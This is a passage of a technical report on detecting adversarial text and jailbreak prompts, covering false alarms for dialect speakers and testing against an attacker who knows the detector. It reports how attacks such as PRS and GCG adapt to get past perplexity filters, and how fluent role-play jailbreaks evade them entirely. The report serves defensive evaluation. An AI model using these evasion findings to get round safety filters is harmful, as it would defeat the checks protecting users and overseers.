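False alarms fall most heavily on people whose ordinary writing resembles an attack. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) measured false alarms for dialect speakers in a related kind of filter, which screens requests to image generators for harmful content. The study had a language model rewrite 2,400 harmless requests in five English dialects and counted how many a filter called NSFW-T flagged.

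| Version of the request | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% |
| African American English | 32.4% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% |
| Indian English | 15.7% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% |

Kim and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar spelling was the cause by adding random typos to the standard requests until a program that compares meanings rated them as different from the originals as the dialect versions were. Dialect raised the share of flagged requests by up to 28 percentage points more than the typos did. The filters were evidently reacting to dialect itself, so the rates in the table don't apply to a detector of misspellings.

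Such a detector could still flag a text because it is written in dialect. One of the African American English requests, about 50 words long, contains "sittin'", "comin'", "da", "lookin'", "lil'" and "o'". If none of these were on the defender's list of known words, an alarm set at six unknown words would flag this request, but only about 4% of ordinary texts of that length (assuming the earlier rate of 5.25% unknown words). Real speakers may use fewer such spellings than a language model imitating them, so a defender should test the detector on texts that people wrote.

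Unequal false alarms also weaken the case for discarding flagged texts. Suppose a fifth of a company's reviewers write Chicano English, the rest write standard English, and the company's detector has the error rates in the table. After the company discards the flagged reviews, Chicano English accounts for only 14% of the remaining reviews. The company has removed some attacks, but also part of the population it wanted to study.

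Retraining on equal amounts of text from each dialect removed the bias in NSFW-T. A defender who counts out-of-vocabulary words can do the equivalent by adding common dialect spellings to the word list and including dialect texts in the sample that sets the threshold. The defender should also check for missed attacks, because a filter can miss more harmful requests when they are written in dialect. OpenAI's moderation filter caught 30.0% of the harmful requests in standard English, but 4.6 percentage points fewer in Jamaican English.

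The error rates of AI-text detectors can't be used to infer how often a filter for adversarial text will flag second-language writers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) found that AI-text detectors misclassified many English-test essays by non-native writers and almost no college essays. These detectors tend to treat predictable text as a sign of AI, and non-native English often has low perplexity, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes. A perplexity filter for adversarial text flags high values, so it might flag these writers less often than native speakers. A count of out-of-vocabulary words might flag them more often if they misspell more words.

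Writers with dyslexia may face a simpler problem, because a count of unknown words can't distinguish accidental misspellings from deliberate ones. If someone misspells three words in twenty, the earlier alarm, set at four unknown words, would go off for 60% of their 20-word texts. In their 200-word texts, the 30 misspellings would exceed the threshold of 18 every time. The defender has to measure how many people with dyslexia misspell that often, particularly with automatic correction switched on. Kim's random typos can't replace that measurement, since people's own errors follow patterns.

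Texts from people with uncommon names, programmers who paste in code and people who write in several languages also need to be measured separately, and some languages need their own threshold. Each group needs a large sample, as the overall threshold does. A few hundred texts are enough to detect a rate as high as the 43.8% above, but not to tell 2% from 3%.

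## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

Nearly all the detection rates given so far come from attacks designed only to mislead the target model. An attack program altered texts until the model's answer changed, and researchers then ran a detector on the results. An attacker who knows about the detector would discard the texts it flags and keep searching. The published rates therefore measure how conspicuous the earlier attacks were and overstate how much protection the detector gives.

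A defence can work much less well when the attack targets it directly. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, tested a repair method that translates each text into another language and back. The synonym attack TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 92.6% to 36.2%. Applying this repair to the altered texts raised accuracy to 76.6%. But when TextFooler attacked the whole system, translation included, accuracy was 36.0%, about the same as with no defence.

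Image researchers faced this problem earlier. According to Jain and colleagues, attackers broke early detectors of adversarial images even when defenders kept the detectors' internal settings secret.

*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) distinguishes static evaluation, in which the attacker doesn't know about the detector, from targeted evaluation, in which the attacker can attack the detector and the model together. The usual argument for targeted evaluation is Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if everything about it is public. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) applies this principle to text detectors. Many detectors of adversarial text are public, since their inventors published the method and often the code.

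Jain and colleagues think that full knowledge is too high a bar for many systems. They would rather test against an attacker who can't see key parts of the defence, such as the detection model. They also note that anyone with full access to an open chatbot could retrain it to stop refusing, and so wouldn't need adversarial text. That is a good argument about jailbreaks of open models, but it doesn't apply to a company's review classifier, which an outsider can't retrain but may be able to imitate. The result of a test with full knowledge also won't get worse if the details leak.

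### A test protocol

A defender can run such a test in five steps:

1. Choose a false positive rate, set the threshold on the system's own ordinary traffic, and leave it alone from then on.
2. Give the attacker the detector, including its score and threshold, and fix how many queries and how much computation the attacker may use.
3. Run several kinds of attack on the same set of texts, all of which the target classified correctly beforehand.
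4. Count an attempt as a success only if the target gives a wrong answer, the detector doesn't flag the text, and readers still take the original meaning from it.
5. Divide the successes by all attempts, and report the result next to the success rate without a detector.

The threshold has to stay fixed because a defender could otherwise lower it until the attacks failed, without counting the legitimate texts it would also block. The attacker's computation has to be limited because attackers who can try more texts succeed more often. Jain and colleagues suggest limiting the number of times the attacker may run the model, and they estimate that existing attacks on language models take 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images.

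The defender should test against several kinds of attack because they don't know which one an attacker will use. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* uses one attack that alters characters, one that alters words, one that rephrases, and one that combines changes at different levels. The defender should count each text as a success for the attacker if any of the attacks worked on it, since a real attacker can also try them all and send the best result.

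### One hundred attempts

Suppose a detector flags 1% of ordinary texts, and the defender tests it against attacks on 100 texts. An attacker who ignores the detector misleads the target on 80 of them, and the detector flags 72 of those 80. The detection rate is therefore 90%, and only 8 of the 100 attempts succeed.

The defender then repeats the test with an attacker who knows the score and the threshold.

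| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target misled | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Target still right | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The attacker now misleads the target only 50 times, because the detector rules out many of the alterations that worked best. Of those 50 texts, 35 also get past the detector. The detector has cut the number of successful attacks from 80 to 35, which may well be worthwhile, but it lets through more than four times as many as the static test suggested.

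The detection rate in the second test is 15 out of 50, or 30%. This figure alone makes the detector look worse than it is, because it excludes the texts for which the attacker found no working attack.

Separate totals don't show how many attempts both misled the target and went unflagged. If a study reports only that 50 of 100 attempts misled the target and 75 went unflagged, anywhere from 25 to 50 could have done both.

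The defender still has to ask readers whether the 35 texts keep their original meaning. If 5 of them don't, the success rate is 30%. A hundred attempts also give only a rough estimate, since an observed rate of 35% is compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 45%. That is precise enough to distinguish 35% from 8%, but not to choose between two detectors whose rates differ by five percentage points.

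### What a trained detector costs the attacker

The most direct evidence that attackers give something up to avoid detection comes from Wang, Bao and colleagues. Their detector is a BERT model trained to tell attacked texts from ordinary ones, and its score is the probability it assigns to a text having been attacked. They trained it on texts produced by four attacks, and each test used 500 attacked and 500 ordinary texts. On MR, a collection of film reviews of about 20 words each, it detected 98.1% of the texts misspelled by DeepWordBug and 92.4% of those from TextBugger, which was not used in training.

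Attacks that replace whole words were harder to detect. The detector caught 81.8% of TextFooler's texts and 79.8% of those from the genetic attack, which it had also not been trained on. It still flagged some replacements that simpler checks accept. For instance, one attack changed "couldn't have done any better" to "couldn't have done any best". The result passed limits on changed meaning, the share of altered words and new grammar errors, but the detector gave it a score of 97.6%.

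Detectors also learned to spot misspellings much faster than synonym swaps. With up to 100 attacked examples, a detector trained only on DeepWordBug rose from 72.7% to 95.0% accuracy. One trained only on TextFooler rose from 67.0% to 74.6%, and kept improving markedly up to about 4,000 examples. Wang, Bao and colleagues suggest that out-of-vocabulary words are an obvious sign of an attack, while synonym swaps leave traces only in meaning and grammar.

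They then ran the attacks again and accepted only texts that the detector scored below 0.5, so every successful text had fooled both the target and the detector. The table compares the results with the success rates a static test would have predicted. Each prediction was calculated for this report from the published rates, by multiplying the attack's success rate without the detector by the share of its texts that the detector missed.

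| Texts and attack | Success, no detector | Missed by detector | Predicted success | Success when texts had to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, DeepWordBug | 82.3% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 8.9% |
| MR, TextFooler | 80.4% | 18.2% | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| MR, BertAttack | 84.7% | 24.7% | 20.9% | 15.4% |
| SST-2, DeepWordBug | 78.6% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 60.9% | 10.4% | 6.3% | 35.9% |
| SST-2, BertAttack | 87.3% | 16.4% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
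| IMDB, DeepWordBug | 74.5% | 6.1% | 4.5% | 28.6% |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 86.6% | 16.8% | 14.5% | 41.9% |
| IMDB, BertAttack | 87.4% | 13.3% | 11.6% | 18.2% |
| MNLI, DeepWordBug | 76.8% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 33.5% |
| MNLI, TextFooler | 86.5% | 12.0% | 10.4% | 45.4% |
| MNLI, BertAttack | 89.8% | 12.4% | 11.1% | 20.5% |

Every attack succeeded much less often when it also had to pass the detector. Averaged over the four text sets, DeepWordBug's success rate fell from 78% to 18%, TextFooler's from 79% to 41%, and BertAttack's from 87% to 16%. On MR, the drops were similar when the target was RoBERTa or ELECTRA instead of BERT.

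BertAttack lost the most, which is surprising because it uses a language model to generate words that fit the context and should therefore produce the most natural text.

The static prediction of the attack's success rate was too low in ten of the twelve cases. The largest error was for misspellings in MNLI, where the detector caught 97.8% of the old attacks but a third of the new attempts still succeeded. In the two exceptions, both with BertAttack on short reviews, the attack did slightly worse than predicted. The two sets of rates come from different samples, and a search that has to avoid flagged texts may also miss solutions it would otherwise have found.

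The DeepWordBug results are the most useful for understanding out-of-vocabulary noise. Misspellings that misled BERT without alerting the detector were rare in MR, a set of film reviews of about 20 words each. They were more than three times as common in IMDB, whose reviews average 215 words, probably because a long text offers more words to choose from and a single typo stands out less. Length can't explain the result for MNLI, whose sentences average 11 words.

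Part of the explanation may be that the detector also had trouble with MNLI's ordinary texts. Judging by the published precision and catch rates, the cut-off of 0.5 flagged 13% to 14% of them, compared with less than 1% to about 9% in the other collections. The test therefore didn't follow the first step of the protocol, and a defender who could accept a false-alarm rate of only 1% would probably have let more attacks through. A slightly higher cut-off wouldn't have helped much, since almost every score in a sample of 1,000 texts was either below 0.1 or above 0.9.

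Two other features of the test may have made the attacks look weaker than they are. The detector had been trained on texts produced by these same attacks, and the attack programs searched as usual, with the detector's score added as one more condition. A program designed from the start to fool both the target model and the detector might lose less of its effectiveness. Wang, Bao and colleagues conclude that the undetectable texts pose the real risk and deserve more attention.

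Another experiment combined the detector with random synonym substitution, which makes the target's answers less predictable to an attacker who tests one version after another. Attacks that allowed for the randomness lowered BERT's accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points more than attacks that didn't. On MR, for example, TextFooler reduced accuracy to 60.1% when it allowed for the randomness and to 66.2% when it didn't. The target classified 86.4% of unattacked reviews correctly, so the attacker could still do considerable damage.

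### Substitutes that are no rarer

Mozes and colleagues, whose FGWS detector relies on rare words, tested attacks that could use only substitutes as frequent as the original words. In preliminary experiments, this restriction substantially reduced the attacks' performance because it left them with fewer candidates, though the paper gives no figures. It also doesn't report whether FGWS would catch the attacks that still succeeded, so the experiment doesn't show how well the detector would cope with them.

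People seem to manage it more easily. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, analysed 170 IMDB film reviews that 43 online workers had altered to mislead a RoBERTa classifier. The table compares the workers with four attack programs, using only texts whose sentiment other readers judged unchanged. The gap is the mean difference in log frequency between the original words and their substitutes, and the factor expresses it as a ratio.

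| Who chose the words | Gap in log frequency | Substitutes rarer by a factor of | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Genetic attack | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| BAE | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| SememePSO | 2.4 | 11 | 0.8 |
| TextFooler | 2.5 | 12 | 0.8 |

In the human-written texts that misled the classifier, the gap was only 0.5. The programs have to choose substitutes from lists of related words or a language model's suggestions, while people can use everything they know about the sentence. The shortage of substitutes that Mozes and colleagues noticed may therefore be a limit of the programs rather than of English.

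Nobody ran FGWS on the human texts, but it might still detect some of them, because the gap varied widely from word to word, with a standard deviation of 3.1. The workers replaced about eight words per review, so even with a small average gap, most of their reviews probably contained at least one word much rarer than the original. If the gaps were independent and normally distributed, about nine reviews in ten would contain a substitute at least twelve times rarer than the word it replaced.

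People also needed only about 11 queries per text, compared with 140,000 for SememePSO on the same kind of review. A defender looking for long runs of nearly identical queries would find little. However, the researchers showed the workers which words mattered most to the classifier, and working that out takes further queries. People succeeded less often than the programs when the researchers accepted any altered text, and matched them only when the text also had to keep its sentiment and read as natural, grammatical English.

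Wang, Xiong and He report that, in their targeted evaluation, FGWS had little effect once the attacker could access it. Their own detector, which takes a vote among 25 randomly reworded copies of the text, held up better. The FGWS result need not contradict the preliminary experiments, because equal frequency is a stricter condition than passing FGWS. A text with rare words can still pass if replacing them barely changes the target's confidence.

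Avoiding one detector can make an attack more visible to another. Yoo and colleagues tested robust density estimation, which examines the target model's internal representation, against attackers who knew the method but didn't have full access to the model. It and similar detectors performed considerably worse. Perplexity and FGWS, which the attackers had not tried to avoid, became better at detecting the same texts.

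A defender might therefore run detectors of both kinds. The protocol would then require testing against an attacker who knows about both. Two detectors that each flag 1% of ordinary texts can together flag up to 2%. Yoo and colleagues suggest adjusting the target model with a small number of attacks that have already been caught. Adjusting RoBERTa with 80 such texts barely changed its accuracy on ordinary texts, from 95.1% to 95.2%.

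### Perplexity filters and stronger attacks

Jain and colleagues also tested their perplexity filters against an attacker who knew about them. They used GCG to search for strings that were both effective and low in perplexity. At one setting, the strings almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. These strings also didn't help the attacker, because the models complied about as often without any added string. The researchers concluded that, "with currently available optimizers", the filter succeeded even against an informed attacker.

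The paper's most successful variant made the models comply with 52% of requests, and 32% of its strings passed a windowed filter. The paper reports these rates separately, without giving the share of strings that did both, which attackers and defenders would want to know. That share could be anywhere from zero to 32%, and would be about 17% if the two outcomes were independent.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, argue that the weak attacks in the earlier paper created a false sense of security. They tested five attacks on ten open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Their filter uses counts from a trillion tokens of ordinary text to estimate how often each token follows the one before it, then calculates the perplexity of every run of eight tokens. They set the threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary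 text passes, and the attacker knew both the filter and the threshold.

Without adaptation, the two attacks that add unusual strings, GCG and the random-search attack PRS, hardly ever got past the filter. After adaptation, PRS succeeded in 82% of attempts on average, compared with 89% without the filter. With the filter, adapted GCG's average fell from 28% to 24%, and adapted AutoDAN's from 22% to 19%. BEAST and PAIR, which write more fluent text, stayed at 10% and 13%. The filter reduced PRS's success by only seven percentage points once the attack adapted, so a static test would have greatly overstated its protection against PRS.

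Results for individual models varied around those averages. PRS fell from 82% to 63% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but only from 97% to 96% on Llama 3.1. For a given amount of computation, the adapted attacks also succeeded less often than the originals on all the models trained to refuse harmful requests, so avoiding detection also took more computation.

The filter was very lenient, with a perplexity threshold of 38,276. The researchers used Llama 2's tokenizer, which has 32,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly at random would give a perplexity of 32,000. The filter therefore flags a run of tokens only if the counts predict it less well than random guessing would, which leaves an attacker a lot of room. But a low false positive rate requires a lenient threshold, and the filters that Jain and colleagues used blocked 6% to 9% of harmless instructions.

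### Attacks that had nothing to hide

In an August 2026 audit, Pratap and colleagues saw no perplexity alarm in 3,000 records, including 346 successful jailbreaks. The prompts were readable requests that used role play, invented personas or hypothetical scenarios. The researchers collected them from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and Discord, and added some of their own.

The 3,000 records come from only 100 prompts, each run on six models and scored at five thresholds. If the detector caught 3% of such prompts in general, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no alarm among 100, so a small catch rate is possible. The successes were also concentrated, with two models, Granite 4.1 and Phi-4, accounting for about 315 of the 346. (A companion rule based on the ratio of tokens did filter 803 other records, so the complete tool was not quite as idle as its perplexity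 score.)

This was a static test. The people who wrote the prompts weren't trying to avoid a perplexity filter, and in the researchers' set-up the attacker didn't know which defence was running. A static test can't show that a detector works, so this would have been a serious weakness in the evidence if the detector had done well. It can still show that a detector fails against a kind of attack, and the weakness hardly matters here because the prompts already avoided every alarm. An attacker who knew about the filter could do no better.

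According to Pratap and colleagues, the attacks also had lower perplexity than the average ordinary prompt. If so, no perplexity threshold would help, because one low enough to catch the attacks would also reject most ordinary prompts.

### Whether the results conflict

The attacker's success rate fell from 78% to 18% in one set of tests, from 89% to 82% in another, and apparently not at all in a third. Most of the difference comes from what the attacker could change. An attacker using DeepWordBug has to make a classifier mislabel an existing text, often of 20 words or fewer, without changing its meaning. Someone attacking a chatbot can add text of almost any length and content, as long as the model still understands the request. That leaves many more texts to try, so it is easier to find one that both fools the model and evades the detector.

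The detectors also differed in strictness. The trained detector flagged as many as one ordinary text in seven, depending on the collection, while the filter that Boreiko and colleagues used flagged one in a thousand. Some of the effectiveness that attacks seem to lose by evading detection in the classifier tests therefore reflects a strict detector that also flags honest writers. The audit of fluent jailbreaks covers attacks that never depended on unusual words, so it doesn't contradict the finding that attacks which do depend on them become much less effective when they must avoid detection.

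Jain's and Boreiko's groups both adapted GCG to a perplexity filter, so their results do conflict. Jain's attack became useless, while Boreiko's kept most of its success, for example 60% instead of 70% on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. Boreiko's attack faced a more lenient filter and also took the filter into account differently, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more. Running Boreiko's attacks at several false positive rates, including one near 9%, would help to separate the two. Until then, a defender should rely on the results of the stronger attack, since the failure of a weak attack is little evidence of how a better one would perform.

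None of these studies let an attacker adapt to a plain count of out-of-vocabulary words, but earlier results suggest what would happen. If the detector flags any 20-word text with at least four unknown words, an attacker who can mislead the target with a single typo, as Charmer often can, would seldom have to change anything to avoid detection. An attacker who needs five typos would have to find a different attack.
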